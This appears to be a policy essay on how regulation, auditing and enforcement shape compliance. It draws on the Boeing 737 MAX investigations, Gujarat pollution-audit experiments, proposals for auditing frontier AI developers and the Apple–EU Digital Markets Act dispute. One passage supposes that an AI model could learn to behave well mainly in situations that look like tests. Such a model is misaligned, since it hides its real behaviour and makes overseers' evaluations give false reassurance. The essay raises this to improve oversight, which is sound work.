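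Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave a false reading. In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the US House Transportation Committee reported that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds when MCAS activated unexpectedly, but in one simulator session a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds and had judged the result catastrophic. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show that Boeing staff worried the FAA might demand more certification work and pilot training if they described MCAS as a new function.

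The committee also found that, in a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the FAA's representatives who replied had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Someone in this position may know about a problem and still have good reason to keep quiet, because the company controls their pay and career.

In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know that Boeing had expanded it to operate at low speeds. Better engineers at the FAA would have helped only if they had received that information.

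There was still a strong case for delegation. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. A manufacturer's engineers also know their aircraft better than any outsider, and American airlines had an excellent safety record in the decade before the crashes. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and that the FAA should continue to delegate. Government engineers also might not always have prevailed, since House investigators described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

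Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system in December 2020, but added safeguards. The FAA must now approve each representative whom a manufacturer selects. The law prohibits managers from interfering with the representatives' work, requires manufacturers to disclose details of safety-critical systems, and restricts delegation of critical design features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had reorganised the programme to reduce interference. But it found that the representatives, who still worked for Boeing, could still face retaliation, for example through decisions about salary.

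### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

An outside auditor may still depend on the firm for next year's contract, though not for a career. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether removing this dependence makes auditors more honest (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

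Since 1996, Gujarat had required every factory with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measured the factory's pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

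The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees
- independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, auditors whose readings had matched the repeat readings more closely received higher fees.

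Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Factories under it also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They probably reacted because the regulator could impose serious penalties, including cutting off their electricity. In the earlier model, honest auditors raise g, so firms do more real work.

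Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. With the same staff and equipment, they reported more truthfully at factories under the new system. Inaccurate reports under the old system therefore came mainly from the auditors' incentives, not from a lack of skill.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. The higher fee may also have mattered on its own, since nobody can measure pollution properly for less than the laboratory work costs. The results also come from small and medium-sized factories in one state over two years. Their auditors measured known pollutants with standard equipment, so a second reading could expose a false one. By contrast, two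 teams testing an AI model for hacking ability could get very different results even if both were honest.

### Who checks AI developers' tests

Developers mostly choose and run their own safety tests, and small choices can change the result. Suppose a model completes a difficult hacking task in 10% of attempts. It will probably fail if the developer gives it one attempt, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Either test could be reasonable, since a real attacker might have one chance or thousands. But a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to choose the single-attempt test, just as a bank has a reason to leave out its doubts about a borrower. The result also depends on the tools the developer gives the model and the time its staff spend getting the best out of it, and the same incentive applies to those choices.

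An AI model could also behave better in tests than in use, as Volkswagen's cars did, without anyone at the company intending it. If training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well mainly in those situations. More tests of the same kind would then give false reassurance.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of frontier AI rely on public information and products that anyone can use. Evaluators with only this access can test how a released model behaves, but they can't tell whether the developer left out unfavourable results or how it uses unreleased models internally. When developers do share confidential information, it is usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when these assessments happen, what they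 cover and what the evaluators publish.

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and the way it makes safety decisions. Depending on the audit, the auditor might examine a model's internal workings, training records and the allocation of computing power, and interview staff. They define four levels of assurance:

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
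|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly covers particular systems | The best current practice, proposed as the minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust and a fuller review of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
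| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Even a level 2 audit could therefore miss the equivalent of Volkswagen's software. An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and each audit to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees accountants in the United States. This body could check auditors' accuracy, as the repeat readings did in Gujarat, if it repeated some tests itself. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from wider auditing, but the gaps they describe in current access exist whether or not their solution is the right one.

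In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. This reverses the arrangement at Boeing, where the company's own employees acted for the regulator. An evaluator who works inside a company could learn about results left out of published reports. But evaluators on site also need the right expertise, as American meat inspection showed. They will also be much less independent if the developer can select them, end their access or stop them from publishing. The pledges will be most useful if the evaluators can see failed and abandoned tests and report concerns to a regulator without the company's permission.

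Under the Illinois law, the developer pays the auditor and will presumably choose it too, unless the state arranges otherwise. The law's safeguards are sensible, and its ban on fees that depend on the findings stops a developer from paying more for a favourable report. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Gujarat's old system also had safeguards and penalties, and they did not stop factories from rewarding lenient auditors with more work.

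The pressure could be stronger in AI because there are so few clients. A Gujarat audit team could take up to 15 factories a year, so losing one meant losing about a fifteenth of its work. An auditor with three frontier developers as clients would lose a third. But a state could easily collect fees from a handful of rich companies and assign the auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder, since few people have the necessary skills and many of those have worked for a developer or hope to. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

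Insurers could do some of the checking, since an insurer loses money if it misses a serious risk. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that this could work for AI catastrophes under a narrow legal mandate, ideally through a specialised insurer that the main developers own jointly. But Trout also describes insurers in other industries that underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.) An insurer would also have very little data to price a disaster that has never happened, so at first it would depend heavily on the developers' own tests.

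## Whether imposed rules are taken up inside the organisation

Outside evaluators can repeat a developer's tests, but the developer's own staff decide how hard to look for problems that nobody has asked about. They will probably look harder if they believe in the rule's purpose. A common worry is that imposing a rule from outside weakens this belief, especially among experts, who may resent instructions from people who know less.

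Laboratory experiments partly support the worry. People follow some rules more when they have chosen them, and some people do less when another person tries to control them. But these experiments did not compare experts with novices. Research inside technology companies suggests an opposite effect, with outside rules helping staff who already care about the aim win their managers' support.

### The same rule, chosen or imposed

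Farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. These patterns are weak evidence that choosing a rule makes people follow it, because communities that write their own rules may have been more cooperative to begin with.

*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. In groups of four, 276 students at Brown University repeatedly played a game in pairs for small sums. In each round a player could cooperate or defect. The table shows the points a player earned.

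| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, no fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with fine | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, defecting always earns more, although both players would gain if both cooperated. The fine takes 12 points from anyone who defects against a cooperative partner. Cooperating then earns more if the partner cooperates too, but still earns less if the partner defects. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, a player should cooperate when

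50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p)

This simplifies to p > 30/32, or about 94%. The fine therefore gives players a reason to cooperate only if they are very confident that their partners will.

After ten rounds without a fine, each group voted on whether to introduce one. The computer then randomly determined whether the votes counted. If they didn't, it randomly determined whether the fine applied. Players learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how many people had voted each way. They then played ten more rounds.

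Groups that chose the fine contain more people who like it than groups that had it imposed on them, so simply comparing the two would be misleading. Dal Bó and colleagues avoided this by comparing people who had voted the same way. Whether a supporter's group chose the fine or had it imposed depended on the computer and the votes of strangers, not on the supporter's own attitudes. The table shows how many players cooperated in the first round after the vote, with the number of players in brackets.

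| Player's own vote | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine | Group rejected the fine | Computer withheld the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% (55) | 58% (33) | 24% (25) | 24% (34) |
| Against the fine | 41% (17) | 42% (31) | 15% (55) | 4% (26) |

Supporters cooperated 24 percentage points more when their group had chosen the fine than when a computer imposed it, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Opponents cooperated at the same rate either way. The researchers calculate that, with the same mix of supporters and opponents, the fine raised cooperation by 50 points when the group chose it and by 36 when the computer imposed it (35, going by their published percentages). The fine was therefore about 40% more effective when chosen, but imposing it still produced most of the effect.

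The gap among supporters stayed between 20 and 32 points in the remaining rounds, although the estimates for single rounds are imprecise. From the third round, opponents also cooperated more under a chosen fine, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters. That effect faded after the sixth round.

When a group votes for the fine, players also learn that at least half of its members wanted it, and may expect those members to cooperate. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this explanation and concluded that it did not account for the result, because opponents of the fine received the same news and it made no difference to their first move.

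Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2024), in *The democracy effect*, used a simpler method that weights supporters and opponents by their shares of all the players. With the cooperation rates above, it gives 63% cooperation under a chosen fine and 50% under an imposed one. They confirmed the effect in the 2010 data, but found no effect in a new experiment in which people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort.

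Choosing a rule may therefore matter most when obeying it is worthwhile only if others obey it too. Reporting an incident on time is about the same burden for an AI developer whatever its competitors do, but delaying a dangerous model puts it at a much greater disadvantage if competitors release theirs. Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause, apparently for this reason. If the laboratory result carries over, letting developers help choose the rules would improve compliance with joint pauses more than with incident reporting. However, the two experiments also differed in other ways, so this is a guess about why their results differ.

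### When control looks like distrust

Even a modest requirement can backfire if people take it as an insult. Falk and Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One participant chose how much to do for a second participant at their own expense. The second could set a minimum beforehand or leave the choice open. The minimum stopped people from doing nothing, but many did less than they would have done without one. The usual explanation is that people see a minimum as a sign of distrust and become less generous. Later replications have found weaker effects, so control may not reduce effort much in general.

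This kind of control also differs from a law. In the experiment, the person who set the minimum stood to gain from it and had decided not to trust one particular partner. SB 53 applies to every developer above the same thresholds, so an engineer has less reason to take it personally. A regulator who singled out one company for extra duties might provoke a stronger reaction.

The earlier model of compliance, c = (E + b)/k, shows why a loss of ownership would be hard to notice. Suppose k stays at 10 and a new rule raises the expected penalty E from 0 to 3 but halves b, the value a firm places on compliance for its own sake.

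| Situation | E | b | Compliance (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Rule enforced, ownership unchanged | 3 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Rule enforced, ownership halved | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Enforcement stops, ownership still halved | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

An inspector would see compliance rise from 0.4 to 0.5 and could reasonably conclude that the rule had worked. The damage would appear only when enforcement stopped and compliance fell to half its original level. It could appear sooner in work that the rule does not cover. For example, staff might carry out every test in the company's safety plan but stop looking for dangers that the plan doesn't mention. While officials enforce the rule, imposing it lowers compliance only if b falls by more than E rises. (The numbers are invented, and the experiments do not show how far imposing a real safety law would reduce b, if at all.)

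### From students to companies

The Brown students earned about $25 each for a little over half an hour, and each student both voted on the rule and was subject to it. In a company, the people who bargain over a rule seldom carry it out. A developer's policy staff comment on the draft law, its lawyers may write much of the frontier framework, and its engineers run the tests.

Letting a firm write its own safety framework may do less than hoped to make the firm follow it willingly. If choosing a rule creates commitment, it would do so mainly among the people who wrote the framework. An engineer who had no part in writing it may see it as one more order from the legal department.

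Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that their results may be especially useful for understanding small settings, including workers' participation in their firms. A large developer could test this by letting a randomly chosen half of its engineering teams design their own testing procedures within the framework, giving the other half a finished procedure, and comparing how many problems each half finds and reports. The developer would need to plant problems in advance, because otherwise a team might find none simply because there were none.

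The students also had a vote, whereas companies that comment on a draft law can only influence it. Having a vote made no immediate difference to the students who opposed the fine. Consulting a company may therefore do little to increase its commitment to the rules if it still dislikes the final text, as Meta did with the EU's Code of Practice.

The 2010 experiment offers slight evidence that people who understand a problem well may be more willing to accept a constraint. Students who scored 100 points higher on the maths part of the SAT, the American university entrance test, were about 11 percentage points more likely to vote for the fine. Students who reasoned further ahead in a separate guessing game were also more likely to support it.

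But this is weak evidence about AI researchers. Maths scores explained only about 3% of the variation in votes, nearly all the students had high scores, and the result concerns support for a rule, not reactions to having one imposed. Experts also often object that a rule is badly designed. A security engineer may accept the aim of protecting model weights and still think a required measure wastes time. The experiment left little room for this objection because the fine was simple and the players could see exactly what it did.

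### How AI staff use outside rules

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" here includes fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of how staff see their work than of what a law changed. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has to follow many of the rules in question.

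Laws seem to affect which issues staff notice. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others and often mentioned EU law, particularly the General Data Protection Regulation. In the United States and Britain, people more often learned about responsible AI from company policies or public debate. Four studies asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and privacy, which has well-established laws, came first in all of them.

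The law may not have caused that ranking. In one of the four surveys, by Jakesch and others, the American public gave privacy even higher priority than practitioners did. Public concern could have produced both the laws and the practitioners' attitudes. Rules may also influence practitioners without penalties, since Australian practitioners said their government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles had influenced them.

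Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness of an issue from attitudes, meaning how much people value responsible AI relative to competing aims such as releasing a product quickly. Attitudes are closer to ownership than awareness is. There is strong evidence that awareness has grown. Vaast, for example, interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023 and found a change. But many of the studies found that staff who recognised the importance of an issue still gave it low priority in their daily work.

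Outside rules can change those priorities without changing anyone's beliefs. In several studies, staff used the risk of breaking the law to persuade managers to pay for responsible AI work. This worked best in companies with established legal and compliance departments, where managers already took legal risk seriously. Some companies expected a law to take effect and wrote policies, created jobs and set aside money beforehand.

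A researcher who has wanted to run a safety test for years may get the staff for it because the company's lawyers want it done. In the model, the rule raises E for the managers, which lets people with a high b do what they already wanted to do. An imposed rule could then increase the influence of the company's experts, which is the opposite of what the resentment theory predicts. The experts most likely to resent the rule would be those whose projects it delays.

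The evidence for this comes mostly from staff describing the arguments they make to their managers. It rarely shows whether those arguments changed product decisions. Managers who fund safety work for legal reasons may also do no more than the law requires. Staff said that arguments based on profit and reputation similarly tended to produce superficial changes.

### When staff lack time or skill

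More than 120 of the 161 studies mention companies giving responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Staff described small teams, insecure jobs and deadlines that left time for only superficial checks. Some companies gave these staff a narrow purpose from the start. According to Deng and colleagues, early research by Metcalf and others found employers telling staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases.

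Legal duties didn't reliably lead companies to support fairness testing. A few studies looked at finance, healthcare and hiring, which already had laws on privacy or discrimination. Companies in these fields often formally required fairness testing, but rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people with the right expertise. Studies since 2023 more often describe established procedures in which staff look for bias early in a project instead of waiting for complaints. This could reflect regulation, better software or the growth of the profession, and interviews can't separate these causes.

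Start-ups had more trouble checking their models for bias than large technology companies did. Crockett and others found in 2021 that people in small businesses and start-ups thought these checks were important but had little time for them because they were under pressure to survive. Large companies were more likely to have a team dedicated to the work. This suggests that smaller companies fall short more from lack of resources than from lack of concern. It does not show that large companies cared more, and the studies did not compare how large and small companies responded to the same new law.

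Many of the people responsible for this work also lacked the training to do it well. Balayn and others found in 2023 that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. Some then used the results to claim that a model was fair. In other research, people tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting the column that recorded sex. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other information, such as a person's job or shopping history.

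A report based on such tests could look just like symbolic compliance, because it would contain plenty of numbers and change nothing important, even if the people who wrote it were trying their best. To tell a lack of skill from a lack of sincerity, an auditor would need to know what they understood as well as what they wrote. Lack of skill is a less convincing excuse for a frontier developer with hundreds of specialists, though even specialists disagree about how to test for some dangerous abilities.

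### When procedures replace the aim

Skilled and sincere staff can still turn a legal aim into a routine that achieves little. Deng and colleagues draw on the work of Lauren Edelman, a legal scholar who studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. The process has roughly four steps:

1. A law states an aim, such as ending discrimination, but leaves unclear what an employer must do.
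2. Employers hire or promote specialists to interpret it, such as human resources managers.
3. The specialists create procedures that the company can document, such as written policies and complaint systems.
4. Courts accept the procedures as evidence that the company took care, even where its treatment of employees has hardly changed.

By the last step, companies have helped to decide what obeying the law means. This can happen without bad faith, because a human resources manager may believe in equal treatment and think a complaint system provides it. Ari Waldman, another legal scholar, later found a similar pattern in how companies handle privacy.

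Edelman's account applies easily to frontier frameworks. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it governs its own safety decisions, but does not specify who must be able to stop a release. A company could create a safety committee, record its meetings and point to the records after an accident. If a court accepted the committee as proof of care without asking whether it had ever changed a decision, other developers would learn that having a committee mattered more than being cautious.

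Deng and colleagues suspect that something similar may already be happening in responsible AI. Companies have added specialist jobs, review procedures and documentation, and some now include good documentation in employees' performance targets. Such a target gives an engineer a reason to record a problem but no extra power to fix it. Practitioners worried that their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Some companies have set up review boards for algorithms, but these are still rare and often lack clear authority or enough resources.

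Still, formal procedures can be useful even if they begin as paperwork. A record of a known risk can help an employee argue for a delay, and makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance later. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. For an AI developer, that could mean listing each serious problem staff reported before a release, who decided what to do about it and what changed as a result. The Illinois audits do some of this.

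It is uncertain how much of this research applies to frontier developers. Most of the studies did not focus on generative AI, and Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies to study next. Safety work seems likely to compete with product deadlines at least as much at frontier developers, but the shortage of skills should be less severe. Their safety staff may also care more about a rule's aim than most employees in the studies, since many people choose such jobs because they worry about AI risk. That worry could equally make them more frustrated with a rule they think is too weak.

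### Whose ownership to measure

Attitudes to a rule vary within a company. Engineers may believe in it while executives treat it as a cost, or an executive may support it in public while the engineers see it as a distraction. Averaging their survey answers would hide the disagreement.

When a new model has a dangerous ability, the company prevents harm only if engineers find it, the safety team reports it clearly and executives act on the report.

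| Situation | Engineers find it | Safety team reports it | Executives act | Chance that all three happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed staff, reluctant executives | 90% | 90% | 30% | 24% |
| Engineers become perfect | 100% | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Executives become more willing | 90% | 90% | 60% | 49% |

In this example, perfect engineers would raise the chance of preventing harm by only 3 percentage points, while more willing executives would double it. The step where people are least committed matters most, and research on responsible AI suggests that this is often the step management controls. Executives also affect the other steps, because they set the safety team's budget and the engineers' deadlines. The weakest step can also be an earlier one, since a cautious executive can't act on a problem that nobody found.

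Ownership should therefore be measured mainly among the executives who control releases and budgets. Their decisions are better evidence than what they say about their values, because they have a strong incentive to say that safety comes first. Researchers could count how often executives delayed a release because the safety team asked them to, and measure how much of the computing power and staff requested by the team they provided. Researchers could also check whether the safety team can stop a launch without the approval of someone responsible for revenue.

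Researchers could then survey engineers and safety staff anonymously, asking whether they had time to investigate the last suspicious test result, what their managers did about it, and whether they would have run the test if no law required it. The last question most closely measures whether staff treat the rules as their own, though people may overestimate how diligent they would be.

Disagreement between staff and executives would also affect how we interpret a company's lobbying. A company might campaign against a bill that most of its engineers would willingly comply with. Its opposition would then reflect what its executives want, but would be a poor guide to how carefully its engineers would run the tests the bill requires.

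## How enforcement changes the response

Staff who want to do safety work find it easier to persuade their managers when breaking a rule could harm the company. The harm depends on how officials respond to a violation. They can advise the company, warn it, fine it, order it to change or shut it out of a market.

The fines in the American AI safety laws are too small to deter the largest developers. Court orders, daily penalties and the loss of a market threaten them much more. The EU's dispute with Apple over digital competition rules fits this, since Apple gave ground in August 2026 after losing in court and while facing penalties of more than €50 million a day. Enforcement against AI developers under the new laws only began that month and has not yet led to a publicly announced fine.

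### Starting with persuasion

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should start with persuasion and escalate only if a firm does not cooperate. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. Most cases end at the bottom, with advice. In the rest, the regulator moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and at the top it suspends or cancels the firm's licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

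The argument for starting with advice is that officials don't know at first why a firm broke a rule. Advice is enough for a firm that misunderstood the rule, but a firm that ignored it to save money needs a threat. Punishing a firm for a misunderstanding wastes effort and may annoy managers who believed in the rule's aim. Giving advice first is an easy way to tell the two kinds of firm apart, because the one that misunderstood will stop breaking the rule.

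A capable firm can exploit this patience. Suppose breaking a rule saves a firm $2 million a year. The regulator responds to the first year's violation with a warning, the second with a $1 million fine and the third with an order that costs the firm $20 million. A firm that knows this can break the rule for two years, gain $3 million and then comply. Officials could prevent this by starting higher up the pyramid with firms that clearly understood the rule, which would include most frontier AI developers.

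The pyramid also needs a severe sanction at the top, and firms must expect the regulator to use it. SB 53 gives California's attorney general few ways to escalate, because its main sanction is a capped civil penalty. The EU's AI Act provides more steps, from requests for information to restrictions on a model.

Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker tested the theory of responsive regulation in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009). They used a survey of about 1,000 large Australian businesses, some of which the country's competition and consumer regulator had investigated. They found little evidence that the regulator escalated and relented as the theory recommends. Where it did, the effects on compliance were small.

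This doesn't show that the approach fails, because the regulator seems to have rarely used it in full. The firms also reported their own treatment and behaviour. And if officials are gentler with firms that already cooperate, gentle treatment will correlate with good compliance even if gentleness has no effect on compliance.

### Inspectors who choose where to go

Responsive regulation depends on officials' judgement, which could be poor or open to influence. Regulators could instead inspect firms at random. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared the two approaches in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), an experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, where they had also run their experiment on auditors.

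In an experiment covering 960 industrial plants, a regulator roughly doubled its inspections of the treatment group but had to assign the extra visits at random. The treatment group complied only slightly more than the other plants.

Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the extra visits than on the visits they chose themselves, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. Suppose 10 plants in 100 are extreme polluters. Twenty random visits would reach two of them on average, while inspectors who guessed three times better than chance would reach six. On the other visits, inspectors would mostly find violations that the regulator was unlikely to punish severely.

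Duflo and colleagues then used a model to separate the effect of more inspections from that of less discretion. They estimated that inspecting plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. Half of the plants were inspected less than once a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might be inspected ten times. But officials knew little about how much each plant polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

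There are few enough frontier developers for a regulator to examine them all, so its discretion matters more in choosing which models and incidents to examine. Officials will have to make that choice partly from the developers' own reports, and if those are incomplete, the choice may be little better than chance.

### Why one fine deters a small firm and not a large one

A fixed fine takes a smaller share of a large firm's revenue. It also has to outweigh a larger gain from breaking the rule, because delaying a product costs a large firm more. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. The table compares a developer of that size with one just large enough for the main duties in the state laws to apply. It assumes that skipping a safety test would bring a release forward by a week and raise that week's sales by 5%.

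| | $600 million in revenue | $70 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipping the test | $0.6 million | $67 million |
| Maximum California fine, one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum New York or Illinois fine, repeat violation | $3 million | $3 million |
| Maximum EU fine | $18 million | $2.1 billion |

A maximum California fine would deter the smaller developer if it thought its chance of having to pay was above 58%. The same fine could not deter the larger developer, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, even if it were certain to have to pay. The EU's maximum fine rises with revenue, so it would deter both developers at the same probability, about 3%.

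These figures exaggerate the difference between Europe and the American states. A state could find many violations in one case, and the EU seldom fines a company the maximum. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The fine was about 0.15% of Apple's revenue of $391 billion in its 2024 financial year.

### What large companies fear more than fines

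An order to change a product or practice can cost far more than a fine, because its cost grows with the business. On the same assumptions, an order that delayed a release by a month would cost the larger developer about $290 million. The EU's AI Office can also restrict a model's availability in serious cases, according to Mondaq. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, each month without access to that market would cost it about $1.2 billion in sales.

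Publicity can hurt a developer whose business customers worry about security, just as it hurt the large chemical companies that feared hostile neighbours more than fines.

Lawsuits also bring discovery, where each side must hand over relevant internal documents and let the other question its staff under oath. This reduces the company's information advantage over the government. The documents can reach investors, customers and other states, which may then sue. A company may therefore settle a case that it could easily afford to lose. But fear of discovery could make a developer less safe if staff stop writing down their doubts about a model.

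### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms to open their products to rivals. It is a competition law, and Apple has an unusually strong reason to resist it, since every sale outside the App Store can cost Apple a commission. But the dispute is a useful comparison for AI safety rules because many of the duties are technical, Apple knows its software better than any official, and it has defended its position on security grounds. The dispute is also much further along than any case under the AI Act.

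| Date | What the EU did | What Apple did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Named Apple a gatekeeper | |
| January 2024 | | Announced that it would allow rival app stores and payment systems, with new fees |
| April 2025 | Fined Apple €500 million and ordered it to let developers direct users to cheaper offers | Appealed, but relaxed some restrictions |
| June 2026 | Rejected Apple's designs for its new assistant, according to Apple | Withheld the assistant from iPhones and iPads in the EU |
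| July 2026 | The EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenges | |
| August 2026 | Welcomed Apple's new terms | Replaced its per-install fee and moved all EU developers to one set of terms |

Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) describes how each change Apple made came with new terms that helped it keep its position. The clearest example is a fee it introduced in 2024, under which developers owed €0.50 a year for each installation above one million. A free app with three million users would have owed €1 million a year even if it earned nothing, so its developer could use a rival app store, as the law intended, but might go bankrupt by doing so.

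The Federal Court of Australia has since reached a similar conclusion, ruling that Apple systematically tries to get round the practical effect of constraints that are "anything other than detailed, prescriptive and precise", according to TechRadar's *Apple just got slapped for 'non-competitive conduct' by Australia’s top court*. Apple disputes many of the findings and plans to appeal. Most duties in frontier AI laws let firms choose how to comply. If the court is right, such rules work badly with a firm that is both inventive and unwilling.

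In June 2026 Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) for keeping the assistant off iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple said the law would force it to give rival assistants almost unlimited access to users' devices, including the ability to read messages and make purchases. It also said attackers could hijack such assistants to steal passwords.

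Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple offered design changes, including a "Trusted System Agent" and an 18-month rollout. Apple says EU regulators rejected every proposal. According to Heute's *Apple-KI*, the European Commission did not accept Apple's argument and thought its compromises, such as an isolating layer between rival assistants and the device, did not go far enough. iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá* quotes a comment to Reuters that withholding Siri AI was Apple's decision alone.

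In October 2026 Siri AI was still missing from iPhones and iPads in the EU, and Heute cites a Bloomberg journalist's view that late March 2027 would be the best case for its release. Apple offers it in the EU on Macs, whose operating system the Commission has not designated under the DMA. If translation problems or privacy law had caused the delay, they would probably have kept it off Macs too. The Mac release therefore supports Apple's claim that the DMA caused the delay, but it doesn't show whether Apple could have complied safely. The security risk is real, since researchers have repeatedly hijacked AI assistants, but Apple would also gain from keeping its rivals out.

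The General Court dismissed all of Apple's actions on 8 July 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules*), though Apple could still appeal on points of law (South China Morning Post, 2026, *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech*). Apple also faced periodic penalties that could exceed €50 million a day if it did not change its terms (Le Courrier du Vietnam, *L’UE salue des mesures prises par Apple*). At that rate, ten days of penalties would have matched the 2025 fine, and a year would have cost more than €18 billion.

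On 18 August Apple announced new terms, effective from 1 October, that replaced the fee per installation with a 5% commission on digital sales in apps from outside the App Store. The developer of the free app with three million users now owes nothing unless the app makes digital sales. Apple (2026) said the changes resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. The Commission welcomed them, said it was not considering periodic penalties for now and promised to monitor how Apple implemented them.

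More than a year passed between the fine and these terms, so the fine alone did not produce them. The threat of daily penalties, the defeat in court or both probably mattered more, though the order of events doesn't show which. Apple may also have preferred a single set of terms for its own reasons.

Apple has only partly given in. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *Apple revamps EU App Store fees to resolve regulatory dispute* that Apple still charges 15% when developers send users to an outside website to buy, although the Commission said in 2025 that developers should be able to tell customers about outside offers free of charge. In November 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined other organisations in asking the Commission to act on a separate duty concerning browser engines, the software that displays web pages. Apple lets rival browsers use their own engines, but according to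 Shivam, in *Why Mozilla wants EU to challenge Apple's iPhone browser restrictions*, Mozilla would have to release a separate app to do this, and its users would have to move their bookmarks and passwords by hand.

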